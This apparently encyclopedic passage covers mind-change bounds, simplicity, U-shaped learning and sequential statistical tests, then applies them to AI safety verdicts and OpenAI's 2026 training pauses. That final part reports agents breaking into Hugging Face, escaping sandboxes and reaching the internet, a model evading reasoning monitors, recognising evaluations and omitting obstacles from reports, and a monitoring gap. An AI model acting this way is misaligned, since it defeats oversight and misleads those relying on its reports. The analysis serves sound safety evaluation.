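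A convergent method that makes a regressive change must later return to the answer it gave up, because that answer is still true. It then completes a *cycle* from a true answer to a false one and back. Conversely, suppose an inquirer leaves an answer and later returns to it while it still fits her evidence. The answer is true on some possible stream, and leaving it was a regressive change on that stream. If her answers always fit the evidence, she can therefore avoid regressive changes only by avoiding cycles.

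One objection to Kelly's argument about retractions is that changing one's mind is often a sign of progress. That objection doesn't apply to regressive changes. Avoiding them also fits the idea behind Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's case for early retractions, that a true belief isn't knowledge if learning further truths would make someone abandon it.

### Why avoiding cycles favours simpler answers

In their argument, Genin and Kelly order hypotheses by simplicity. H₁ is *simpler* than a rival H₂ if all finite evidence that fits H₁ also fits H₂. When H₁ is true, H₂ is false, but no observation ever refutes H₂. For example, "all ravens are black" is simpler than "some raven is not black." A causal graph is simpler than one with the same links and more, because the larger graph can explain any correlations that the smaller one can.

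This ordering is partial, which means that some hypotheses are neither simpler than each other nor equally simple. Where it does rank two hypotheses, it agrees with the simplicity ranks of the previous section. Any evidence that singles out H₁ in some round of removal also fits H₂, so an earlier round must already have removed H₂. The simpler hypothesis therefore has the higher rank. (The encyclopedia gives it the lower one at this point, contrary to its own definition.)

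According to the theorem, a convergent method that never produces a cycle also never gives an answer while a simpler answer fits the evidence. To see why, suppose an inquirer answers H₂ although the simpler H₁ still fits.

1. An opponent follows a stream on which H₁ is true until she answers H₁.
2. Her evidence fits H₁, so it also fits H₂. The opponent switches to a stream on which H₂ is true.
3. She must eventually return to H₂, which completes a cycle. On this stream H₂ was true from the start, so her move to H₁ was regressive.

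If H₁ had been true, her only change of verdict would have been progressive. An inquirer who ignores the razor can therefore abandon the true hypothesis only when the truth is complex. In *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry*, Genin (2018) concludes that the argument supports preferring simplicity especially if the truth is complex.

Genin also loosens the ordering, because irrelevant possibilities can keep one answer from counting as simpler than another. Suppose the rival answers are "all ravens are black, or the first is white" and "the first is black and some later one is not". A white first raven fits only the first answer, so neither is simpler by the definition above. But someone who gives the second answer after seeing only black ravens is in the contrarian's position. Genin counts an answer as simpler than a rival if there is at least one stream on which the answer is true and the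 rival is false but never refuted, because the opponent needs only one such stream to force a cycle.

### What an inquirer may still do

Avoiding regressive changes is a weaker aim than avoiding mind changes altogether. In the emerald problem with infinitely many possible dates, one change is always enough. But an inquirer could predict, before each of the first thousand emeralds, that it and all later ones will be blue. If every emerald is green, she moves from one grue hypothesis to the next and reaches "all green" with her thousandth change. None of these changes is regressive, since every answer she gave up was false.

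The theorem doesn't rule this out, because "all green" is no simpler, in the relevant sense, than any particular grue hypothesis. A hundred green emeralds refute the hypothesis that the colour changes at the hundredth.

She does have to keep each grue hypothesis until an emerald refutes it. If she predicts a change to blue at the hundredth emerald but switches to "all green" after seeing three, and the hundredth is blue, her switch was regressive. To converge, she must also eventually stop projecting grue hypotheses if the emeralds stay green.

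The weaker aim also permits guessing when two answers are equally simple. Someone who hears a particle she can't yet see may guess that it is an A, since she won't return to that guess once she has seen a B. To exclude such guesses, Kelly and Genin use a stricter standard in *The Topology of Empirical Simplicity*. A method meets it if, for every sequence of mutually contradictory answers the method can produce, an opponent can force every other convergent method to produce that sequence too. They prove that this requires *patience*, which means never ruling out any of the simplest answers that fit the evidence.

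Some problems have no method that meets this standard. In one example, a curve is either a polynomial or a sum of sines and cosines, and the inquirer knows neither the type nor the degree. Requiring methods to avoid cycles gives weaker advice, but it applies more widely and is harder to dismiss.

### When a question forces regressive changes

An inquirer who always gives a definite answer to a yes-or-no question switches between the true answer and the false one each time she reverses. If her method converges to the truth, her last reversal is to the true answer, the one before it is to the false answer, and so on back to the first. So if she reverses r times on some stream, r/2 of those reversals, rounded down, are regressive, meaning that they take her away from the truth.

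Many questions therefore force regressive changes on every convergent method. For "exactly two swans are black", an opponent can make any such method go from no to yes and back to no. If three swans are black, "no" was correct at the start, and the inquirer gave it up when she saw the second black swan. Bob, who may have to reverse his verdict on Alice's collateral five times, may give up the right answer twice.

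A more detailed question can remove the cycles. Suppose the ornithologist instead asks whether fewer than two, exactly two, or more than two swans are black. She can always give the first of these answers that the evidence hasn't refuted. Since observations can't restore a refuted answer, she never goes back to one. Kelly and Genin credit Baltag and colleagues with the general result that if some method can answer a question in the limit, some method can answer a more detailed version of it without cycles.

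The more detailed answers still imply the old yes-or-no verdicts, which go from no to yes and back to no. Anyone who acts only on those verdicts therefore still sees the cycle, though someone who reads the full answer can see that the second "no" has a different basis from the first.

### U-shaped learning

Developmental psychologists describe a similar regressive change. A child may say "went", then "goed" after learning the rule for regular verbs, and later "went" again. They call this *U-shaped learning* because performance falls before it recovers.

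In the 2000s, computer scientists asked whether a learning program ever needs to behave this way. They considered programs that see only the sentences of an unknown language and output grammars for it. If the program must settle on a single correct grammar, U-shapes are never necessary, because any class of languages that some program can learn can also be learned by one that never abandons a correct grammar for an incorrect one.

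The result changes if the program may keep switching between grammars forever, as long as they all generate the right language from some point on. Under this looser criterion, programs can learn some classes only with U-shapes.

Carlucci, Case, Jain and Stephan studied the cases in between in *Non U-shaped Vacillatory and Team Learning* (2005). They let the program end up alternating among at most b correct grammars, where b is two or more. Programs can learn more classes this way than by settling on one grammar, but learning any of the additional classes requires U-shapes.

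When b = 2, a program can avoid U-shapes if it may switch among any number of correct grammars. When b = 3, there is a class for which even that isn't enough. So a learner with limited computing power may have to switch from a correct grammar to a wrong one in order to learn some classes.

### Why statistical claims have no mind-change bound

All these arguments rely on finite evidence refuting some of the answers, but no finite sample can refute a claim that a rate is strictly between 0% and 100%. If the claim is that a component fails in 1% of uses, ten failures in ten uses would have a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, but they would still be possible.

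Every finite sequence of successes and failures is compatible with every failure rate strictly between 0 and 1, so evidence never isolates a hypothesis about the rate. Cantor's procedure therefore has nothing to remove, and no ordinal is large enough to bound the number of mind changes. The ordering by simplicity becomes useless for the same reason. This led the philosopher Elliott Sober to doubt that Kelly's and Schulte's arguments apply to theories that only make observations more or less probable.

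An opponent who chose the observations could make an inquirer keep reversing her verdict forever. When the observations are random, we can instead ask how many reversals to expect.

### Repeating a test on new data

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a coin is fair. Every day she tosses it many times and bases her verdict on a test of that day's tosses alone. The test has a *level* of 5%, which means that if the coin is fair, the test has a 5% chance of rejecting that hypothesis.

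If the coin is fair, the probability that she makes at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, over 20 days and more than 99% over 100 days. Her verdict changes from one day to the next with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, so she reverses about once every ten or eleven days, and half of these reversals are regressive. If she continues forever, she rejects the true hypothesis infinitely often with probability 1, so she never converges.

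She can avoid this by making the tests stricter over time. Suppose the k-th test has level 0.05/2ᵏ, which gives 2.5% on the first day, 1.25% on the second, and so on. The expected number of false rejections is the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the days are independent, and this sum is at most 0.05 even over infinitely many days. The probability of ever making a false rejection is therefore also at most 0.05. Each false rejection adds at most two reversals, so the expected number of reversals on a fair coin is at most 0.1.

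The levels don't have to fall so quickly, but their sum must be finite:

| Level of the k-th test | Level on day 20 | Expected false rejections over all days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | infinite |
| 0.05/k | 0.0025 | infinite |
| 0.05/(k(k+1)) | 0.00012 | 0.05 |
| 0.05/2ᵏ | 0.00000005 | 0.05 |

Stricter tests make it harder to detect a biased coin. If the inspector tosses a coin only 20 times a day, a fair coin has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing any particular sequence. From day 16 on, the significance level for day k, 0.05/2ᵏ, is lower than that, so she could not reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair even if she got 20 heads. To detect every possible bias eventually, she has to keep increasing the number of tosses per day.

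Genin similarly distinguishes between limiting the chance of error at each sample size and limiting the sum of these chances over all sample sizes. The second requirement is stricter, but he proves that exactly the same statistical claims are verifiable under both.

### Testing after every observation

An inspector who pools all her tosses will usually learn more than one who starts afresh each day. But if she repeats an ordinary test as the data accumulate, she will reject a true hypothesis more often than the test's stated level. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that after 20 equally spaced tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false rejection is about 25%. This is less than the 64% for separate batches because each test reuses the data from earlier tests. After 1,000 tests, the probability is over 50%.

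Let Z be the number of heads after n tosses minus n/2, divided by √n/2, the typical size of a random deviation. The ordinary test rejects the hypothesis when Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The *law of the iterated logarithm* describes how far Z gets from 0 in the long run when the coin is fair. With probability 1, Z keeps coming close to both √(2 ln ln n) and −√(2 ln ln n), but goes beyond either limit by 10%, or any other fixed percentage, only finitely often.

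Since √(2 ln ln n) grows without limit, Z rises above 1.96 and falls below −1.96 infinitely often, passing back through the values in between each time. The inspector therefore rejects the true hypothesis and returns to it infinitely many times, just as she would with separate batches.

The limit grows very slowly, reaching 1.96 at around 900 tosses and 3 only at around 10³⁹. The threshold doesn't have to rise much faster for her to settle on the right verdict. But besides a guarantee that false rejections eventually stop, she will usually want a low probability of ever making one.

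### Tests that allow stopping at any time

*Anytime-valid* tests provide such a guarantee. One way to construct them is to let the inspector bet against the hypothesis. She starts with one unit of play money and bets on each toss at even odds, never staking more than she has. If the coin is fair, no betting strategy can raise her expected wealth above 1, even if she plans to stop as soon as she has 20 units. Her probability of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1/20. Jean Ville proved the general form of this inequality in 1939.

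So if she rejects the hypothesis when her wealth reaches 20, the probability that she ever rejects a fair coin is at most 5%, however often she checks. She can also use the results to decide when to stop, which an ordinary test doesn't allow.

To detect a bias of unknown size and direction, she can spread her unit evenly over strategies suited to every possible bias. After n tosses with h heads, her wealth is

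2ⁿ / ((n + 1) · C(n, h)),

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h of the n tosses. On a biased coin this grows without limit with probability 1. In return for the stronger guarantee, she needs more evidence at any given stage. After 100 tosses, an ordinary test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis if there are at least 61 heads or at least 61 tails, whereas this test requires 66.

A false rejection can be reversed. Suppose she switches to "biased" when her wealth reaches 20 and returns to "fair" if it falls back to 1 or less. If the coin is fair, her wealth approaches 0 with probability 1, so she ends with the right verdict. Starting from a wealth of 1 or less, she reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. The expected number of false rejections is therefore at most 1/20 + 1/400 + …, which equals 1/19. Counting the switches back to "fair", the expected number of reversals is at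 most 2/19.

This bounds an average, so it is weaker than the mind-change bounds of the earlier sections. Some sequences of tosses make her reverse any number of times, but they are improbable if the coin is fair.

### Chance reversals

For random samples, Genin instead considers how a method's probability of giving the true answer depends on the sample size. A *chance reversal* occurs when this probability is lower for a larger sample than for a smaller one.

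In his example, researchers plan to test whether a drug is better than existing migraine treatments. If it is, their method has a 50% chance of detecting this with 100 patients. They run the study and correctly conclude that the drug is better. Someone then proposes repeating the study with 150 patients, which would be more expensive but have only a 40% chance of detecting that the drug is better.

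Ordinary tests can behave this way. The table shows a test of whether a coin favours heads, with a significance level of at most 5%. The coin lands heads 80% of the time.

| Tosses | Heads needed to reject "fair" | False rejection if the coin is fair | Correct rejection at 80% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 33% |
| 6 | 6 | 1.6% | 26% |
| 7 | 7 | 0.8% | 21% |
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 50% |
| 9 | 8 | 2.0% | 44% |
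| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 38% |
| 11 | 9 | 3.3% | 62% |

The chance of a correct rejection falls from 33% to 21% between five and seven tosses. Requiring only six heads out of seven would raise the chance of a false rejection above 5%, so the test must require all seven. At eight tosses it can allow one tail, and the chance of a correct rejection rises sharply. Michael Chernick and Christine Liu described this sawtooth pattern in standard tests in 2002, and other researchers have raised the problem in vaccine studies, agronomy and consumer safety regulation.

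When a chance reversal occurs, some inquirers give the true answer and then abandon it. If the probability of the true answer falls by 10 percentage points as a sample grows, at least 10% of inquirers who use the method at both sizes will do this. But inquirers can also abandon the true answer without any chance reversal. In the daily tests with level 0.05/k, the chance of correctly accepting a fair coin rises every day and approaches 1, yet the inspector rejects the hypothesis infinitely often. Preventing chance reversals therefore doesn't limit how often an inquirer changes her mind.

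### Keeping the falls small

Ideally, the chance of giving the true answer would always rise with the sample size. Genin proves that this is typically impossible if the chance of a false rejection must approach 0. Suppose a method has a 4% chance of calling a fair coin biased after 100 tosses and a 1% chance after 10,000. The chances are almost the same for a coin with an extremely small bias, but "biased" is now the true answer, so the chance of giving the true answer falls by about three percentage points.

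He therefore asks for methods whose chance of giving the true answer never falls by as much as α between any two sample sizes, where α is a small number chosen in advance. The encyclopedia describes this requirement only for successive sample sizes, which would allow small falls to add up to a large one.

Genin proves that such methods exist for every α above 0 if we can list the possible answers so that no answer is simpler than one listed before it. (For statistical claims, he defines simplicity by which claims a test can reject with an arbitrarily small chance of error, rather than by which claims evidence contradicts.) If someone wants to know how many of two coins are biased, the list is "neither", "exactly one" and "both". The method first tests whether neither coin is biased. If it rejects this, it tests whether at most one is. It then gives the first answer on the list that the tests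 haven't rejected.

Genin uses a separate part of the sample for each test, which makes the tests independent, and limits any fall in the k-th test's probability of a correct result to α/2ᵏ as the sample grows. If α is 8%, this probability may fall by up to 4 points for the first test and 2 for the second. When exactly one coin is biased, the method is right if the first test rejects and the second does not. Suppose the probabilities of these two events fall from 90% and 98% to 86% and 96% with a larger sample. The method's chance of being right then drops from about 88% to 83%, which is within the 8-point limit. The allowed falls add up to less than α however long the list of tests is. Splitting the sample wastes data, so the construction is more useful as a proof that such methods are possible than as a guide to designing a good one.

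A second theorem connects small falls with Ockham's razor. If a method's chance of giving the true answer never falls by α or more as the sample grows, then at every sample size it gives an answer more complex than the truth with probability at most α. This is again because nearby possibilities are hard to tell apart. Suppose a method calls a fair coin biased with probability 20% after 100 tosses. It must eventually call the fair coin fair with probability close to 1. It behaves almost the same way on a coin with a small enough bias, so its chance of correctly calling that coin biased falls from about 20% to nearly 0.

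Kelly and Genin interpret the level of a test as a tolerance for reversals. They simulated a method that decides which of two averages differ from zero by always choosing the most probable model. The method chose too complex a model up to 20% of the time when every model had the same initial probability, and up to 7% of the time when simpler models had a higher initial probability.

The theorem depends on the possibility of arbitrarily small biases. If an inquirer knows that a coin is either fair or lands heads at least 60% of the time, the argument fails because no possible biased coin is close enough to a fair one. She can then limit her chance of error, whether the coin is fair or biased, by choosing a large enough sample before she answers.

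The wording of the question can also make large falls unavoidable, just as it forced a regressive change in the swan example. Suppose the question is whether exactly one of two coins is biased. "No" covers both "neither" and "both", so each answer is simpler than the other in Genin's sense, and no suitable list exists. If the first coin has a very small bias and the second a far smaller one, a convergent method will, with probability close to 1, answer "no" at first, "yes" when the sample is large enough to reveal the first bias, and "no" again when it is large enough to reveal the second. The true answer is "no" throughout, but the method's probability of giving it falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 when the first bias is revealed. Asking how many coins are biased avoids this fall.

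In a 2020 paper, Genin and Conor Mayo-Wilson studied causal models in which each variable is a linear function of its causes plus noise that is not normally distributed. If no hidden variable influences two of the observed ones, a method can find the direction of a causal arrow while keeping the chance of a wrong direction below any chosen level at every sample size. Genin showed in 2021 that no method can do this when there may be hidden common causes, even under assumptions that allow a method to find the right direction in the limit.

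## How often a safety verdict may have to reverse

Before a company releases an AI system, someone has to judge whether it is safe, and later evidence can overturn that judgment. A mind-change bound can limit how often this happens if we specify what the judgment claims and what evidence could follow. The calculations below are this reference's own and apply results from earlier sections to a simplified case, in which an evaluator records each use of an AI system as either clean or a failure.

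### A system that nobody changes

Suppose first that nobody alters the system and that "safe" means no failure ever appears in the record. The claim that the system is safe then has the same structure as "all ravens are black", so an evaluator who starts from "safe" reverses at most once, when the first failure appears.

An evaluator who starts with the verdict "unsafe" may have to reverse it twice, first to "safe" after a clean record and then back to "unsafe" when a failure appears. She can avoid the extra reversal, without calling an untested system safe, by giving no verdict at first. She can test for as long as she likes, provided she eventually answers "safe" if the record stays clean.

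In practice, "unsafe" and ? may lead to the same decision, which is not to release the system yet. The bounds differ because an evaluator who says "unsafe" has made a claim she may have to take back.

A developer might tolerate some failures. The claim that at most ten failures will ever appear is also refutable, since an eleventh would contradict it, so a method that starts with "safe" still has to reverse its verdict at most once. But there is no bound on reversals for the claim that fewer than one use in a million fails in the long run, or for other claims about rates. The evaluator would need statistical tests for it.

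### When developers can patch the system

Developers usually respond to a failure by changing the system. Suppose they patch a version only after it has failed, and each patch creates a new version. The evaluator wants to know whether the final version, which is never patched, is free of failures. She assumes that there will be at most k patches and that the record shows every failure and patch.

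She can answer "safe" while the current version has a clean record and "unsafe" once it has failed. This method converges because the version left after the last patch either fails at some point or never does. She returns to "safe" at most k times, once per patch, and moves to "unsafe" at most k + 1 times, once per version. She therefore reverses at most 2k + 1 times, or seven times if k is three.

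| Event | Verdict | Reversals so far | Most that can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | safe | 0 | 7 |
| version 1 fails | unsafe | 1 | 6 |
| first patch | safe | 2 | 5 |
| version 2 fails | unsafe | 3 | 4 |
| second patch | safe | 4 | 3 |
| version 3 fails | unsafe | 5 | 2 |
| third patch | safe | 6 | 1 |
| version 4 fails | unsafe | 7 | 0 |

No convergent method that starts from "safe" can guarantee fewer than 2k + 1 reversals. An opponent can force all of them by waiting until the evaluator's verdict fits the record so far before producing the next failure or patch. Bob had the same bound for Alice's collateral, with shortfalls in place of failures and recoveries in place of patches.

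Starting from "unsafe" again costs one extra reversal, which makes eight for three patches, and withholding at the start again avoids it.

After a patch, the evaluator could keep the verdict "unsafe" until the new version has completed a thousand clean uses. Her worst case is still seven reversals, because every failure could come after the thousandth use. But each time a new version fails sooner, she avoids two reversals. If the patch worked, she reaches the right verdict a thousand uses later than if she had trusted it at once.

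### When the limit becomes known later

Often nobody can say at the start how many patches there will be. Suppose the report on the first failure gives the maximum number of patches the developers can still make. The evaluator's bound is then ω. If that number is three, her counter falls from ω to 6 when she switches to "unsafe".

If she starts from "unsafe", her bound is ω+1, because on a clean record she must switch to "safe" before any failure reveals the limit.

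Now suppose the developers have to understand the fault before they can set a limit on patches, so the limit becomes known only with the first patch. The bound from "safe" is then ω+1, because the first reversal again comes before the limit is known. The counter falls to ω at the first failure. If the developers announce with the first patch that at most two more can follow, the counter falls to 5, because each of the three remaining versions can fail and the developers can patch two of them.

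With a limit of three patches, the evaluator may have to reverse her verdict seven times in each of these cases. The cases differ only in when she learns this.

### When no limit ever becomes known

If the evaluator assumes only that the patches will eventually stop, her method still converges, because there will be a last version. But she has no bound on how many times it may reverse its verdict, not even an infinite one. She is in the same position as the ornithologist who knows only that all but finitely many swans have the same colour.

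If failures and patches may continue forever, no method converges on every stream, because an opponent can make the evaluator alternate between "safe" and "unsafe" without end. Her method fails on that stream whether we count the claim as true or false, because she never settles on a verdict. It seems natural to count it as false, since the stream has no last version.

| Assumption about patches | Bound from "safe" | Counter when the limit is three |
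|---|---|---|
| at most k | 2k + 1 | 7 → 6 → 5 → … → 0 |
| the first failure reveals a limit | ω | ω → 6 → 5 → … → 0 |
| the first patch reveals a limit | ω+1 | ω+1 → ω → 5 → … → 0 |
| finitely many, with no limit ever revealed | none, but some methods converge | |
| possibly endless | none, and no method converges on every stream | |

An evaluator who can't rule out endless patching can still ask a narrower question, as Bob did about the collateral. She can judge the claim "There will be at most three patches, and the last version is free of failures" with at most seven reversals, however many patches are possible. But a fourth patch would make this claim permanently false, even if a later version never failed, so she should not report her answer as a verdict on that version.

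### What an exceeded bound proves

An evaluator's bound on reversals depends on an assumption, and clean tests can't replace that assumption. If she assumes at most three patches, her eighth reversal could happen only at a fourth patch, which would contradict the assumption. In general, if she follows a method with a bound of n and reverses more than n times, the evidence stream must be one that her assumption excluded.

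If she has made several assumptions, she can't tell from the extra reversal alone which one was wrong. Suppose she calls an unpatched system unsafe because of a recorded failure, then learns that the failure was a logging error. If she goes back to "safe", she has reversed twice on a question with a bound of one. Her mistake was to assume that every recorded failure really happened.

Exceeding a bound also undermines a verdict that had seemed final. The seventh reversal made her certain that the last version was unsafe, but the fourth patch removed that certainty. Like Bob, she could never have been certain that it was safe.

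She learns much less when the reversals stay within the bound, because after two reversals the record looks the same whether the limit is three patches or three hundred.

She could respond to a fourth patch by assuming at most four, with a bound of nine, and to a fifth by assuming at most five. But if she is willing to raise the limit every time, she assumes only that the patches will stop eventually. That assumption gives her no bound, and no record could prove it wrong.

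### Unequal costs

A mind-change bound counts every reversal equally, although a false "safe" and a false "unsafe" can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose that the developer recalls the system whenever the verdict changes to "unsafe", at a cost of 100 units, and releases it whenever the verdict changes to "safe", at a cost of 1. With at most three patches, an evaluator who starts from "safe" faces at most four recalls and three releases, which cost 403. If she starts from "unsafe", the worst case is four of each, which costs 404. The extra reversal made "unsafe" look like the worse start, but it adds only 1 unit to the worst-case cost.

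An evaluator can't reduce the worst-case number of recalls by much, because an opponent can force four from any convergent method. But the methods may differ greatly in how much harm they allow. A failure during testing may delay the developer by a few hours, while the same failure after release could harm the public. If the evaluator tests each version ten thousand times before calling it safe, she catches every defect that shows up in those tests. In the worst case, every defect appears just after the tests end, and she does no better than someone who released each version immediately.

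To decide how long to test, the evaluator has to give the reversals different weights and also estimate how likely a defect is to appear early. The theory so far contains no such probabilities.

Treating every system as unsafe until further notice would also have drawbacks. In *Path to Astra*, a 2026 post about a model with strong hacking skills, OpenAI warns that its extra safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including efforts to defend computer systems. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

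### Failures that never enter the record

So far, a system has counted as safe if no failure appears in the record. But people who ask about safety usually want to know whether failures will happen, recorded or not. If a safe system and an unsafe one would produce the same record, no method can be right about both, since a method's answers depend only on the record. The question then has no mind-change bound, and even an infinite record would not settle it.

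This could happen if the record contains only tests and the system behaves well whenever it recognises one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning, and it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. These results make it harder to assume that every failure will reach the evaluator, though they don't prove that the model hides failures in use.

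Monitoring software can have gaps of its own. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by using tools.)

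An evaluator can make the question refutable again by adding post-release activity to the record, if every failure there eventually comes to light, though this may take a while. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July 2026 and has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A late discovery doesn't add to the number of reversals, but it leaves a false "safe" verdict in place for longer.

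### Judging each version separately

The seven reversals in the three-patch example all concern whether the last version is free of failures. Suppose the first three versions fail and the fourth never does. The evaluator's initial verdict of "safe" was then true. Her three switches to "unsafe" were regressive, even though the current version had really failed each time, because the verdict is about the last version.

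If she judges each version separately, she has four questions, each with a bound of one reversal when she starts from "safe". The four failures cause four reversals. The other three changes no longer count as reversals, because each is a first answer about a new version. A developer could truthfully announce that no verdict on any version has reversed more than once, even though a customer who always uses the current version has seen the advice change seven times.

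Before counting reversals in a real case, we therefore have to decide whether the verdicts answer the same question.

### OpenAI's pauses and restarts in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused work with its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

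OpenAI had a separate concern about Astra, a model it had not yet released and that had no part in the July incident. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, requires stronger safeguards at that level, both during development and before release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

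OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 under new safety requirements. On September 1 it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the critical level, but judged its safeguards good enough for release. One piece of evidence was a test, based on the July incident, that let a model attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

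Later in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the company would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. On September 28, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation and how it told users about the work it had done.

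OpenAI resumed training without internet access on October 1, after an 11-day pause. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that the agents could escape, move between systems and reach the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's repairs of the weaknesses found in their own review.

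On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. A week later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relayed an Axios report that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had described some unreleased models as harder to control. Some of these models might never be released to the public, but neither company had announced a general halt.

### Reversals or new verdicts?

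Suppose we read each pause as the verdict "unsafe to train" and each restart as "safe to train". The verdict then reversed four times by October 1, going from safe to unsafe and back twice. An evaluator who assumed that one round of repairs would be enough would have had a bound of three reversals, and the second restart would have refuted her assumption. If she had allowed for two rounds, she would have one reversal left.

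This reading is only a reconstruction. OpenAI didn't issue its decisions as verdicts on a single claim, and some smaller training continued during the first pause. The count also depends heavily on the question, as the table shows.

| Question | Verdicts in order | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe to train OpenAI's most capable models? | yes, no, yes, no, yes | 4 |
| Were the research safeguards of early July adequate? | yes, no | 1 |
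| Were the new safeguards of August adequate? | yes, then no if they applied to the September run | 0 or 1 |
| Are the safeguards of October adequate? | yes | 0 |
| Does Astra have critical hacking capabilities? | ?, yes | 0 |
| Is GPT-6.1 Astra ready for release? | no | 0 |
| Is GPT-6.2 Astra ready for release? | yes | 0 |

The clearest reversal concerns the research safeguards in place in early July. OpenAI had in effect treated them as adequate by running its agents under them, and the break-in showed they were not. The company maintains that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident, so by its account the verdict on those safeguards did not change.

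Each restart followed changes to the safeguards. Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest. Afterwards it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. It also isolated risky work more strictly. The judgment that training could resume was therefore about different safeguards from the ones that had failed. The September incident reversed that judgment only if the new requirements already covered the run involved.

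The models were changing too. In a July post about a model built for long tasks, OpenAI said that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their test environment, whereas the new one often kept looking for a way out. An environment that has never failed with one model can therefore fail with the next, so a safety verdict has to take into account the model as well as the environment.

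OpenAI also raised its standards. In August it began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and it kept many projects on hold until they met the new security requirements. The same evidence can meet the old standard but not the new one, so a project could be correctly judged adequate in June and inadequate in August without having become more dangerous. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, which fits a general change in standards better than a single failure overturning a verdict.

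The announcements about Astra involve no reversal. "We cannot rule it out" is close to withholding a verdict, so the later "yes" was a first answer. OpenAI could also consistently call Astra both critical and ready for release, because the first judgment is about what the model can do and the second is about the model together with its safeguards. The August announcement still had practical consequences, because OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before reaching a verdict.

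The decisions on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra concern different models, so the November release didn't reverse the September decision. It is less clear that OpenAI held both models to the same standard. Its complaints about GPT-6.1 included how the model described its work to users, and GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 to omit obstacles from its reports. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that the company is investigating why. GPT-6.2 may still have improved on GPT-6.1 in this respect, but only results for both models on the same tests could show whether it did.

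Most of the changes therefore look like new verdicts on changed models, safeguards and standards. One is clearly a reversal, and a second may be. This is a fair description of OpenAI's reasoning, but it does little to reassure someone who has to rely on the company's judgment from month to month. Each question allows at most one reversal, but every new model or safeguard raises another question, and nobody has limited how many there will be.
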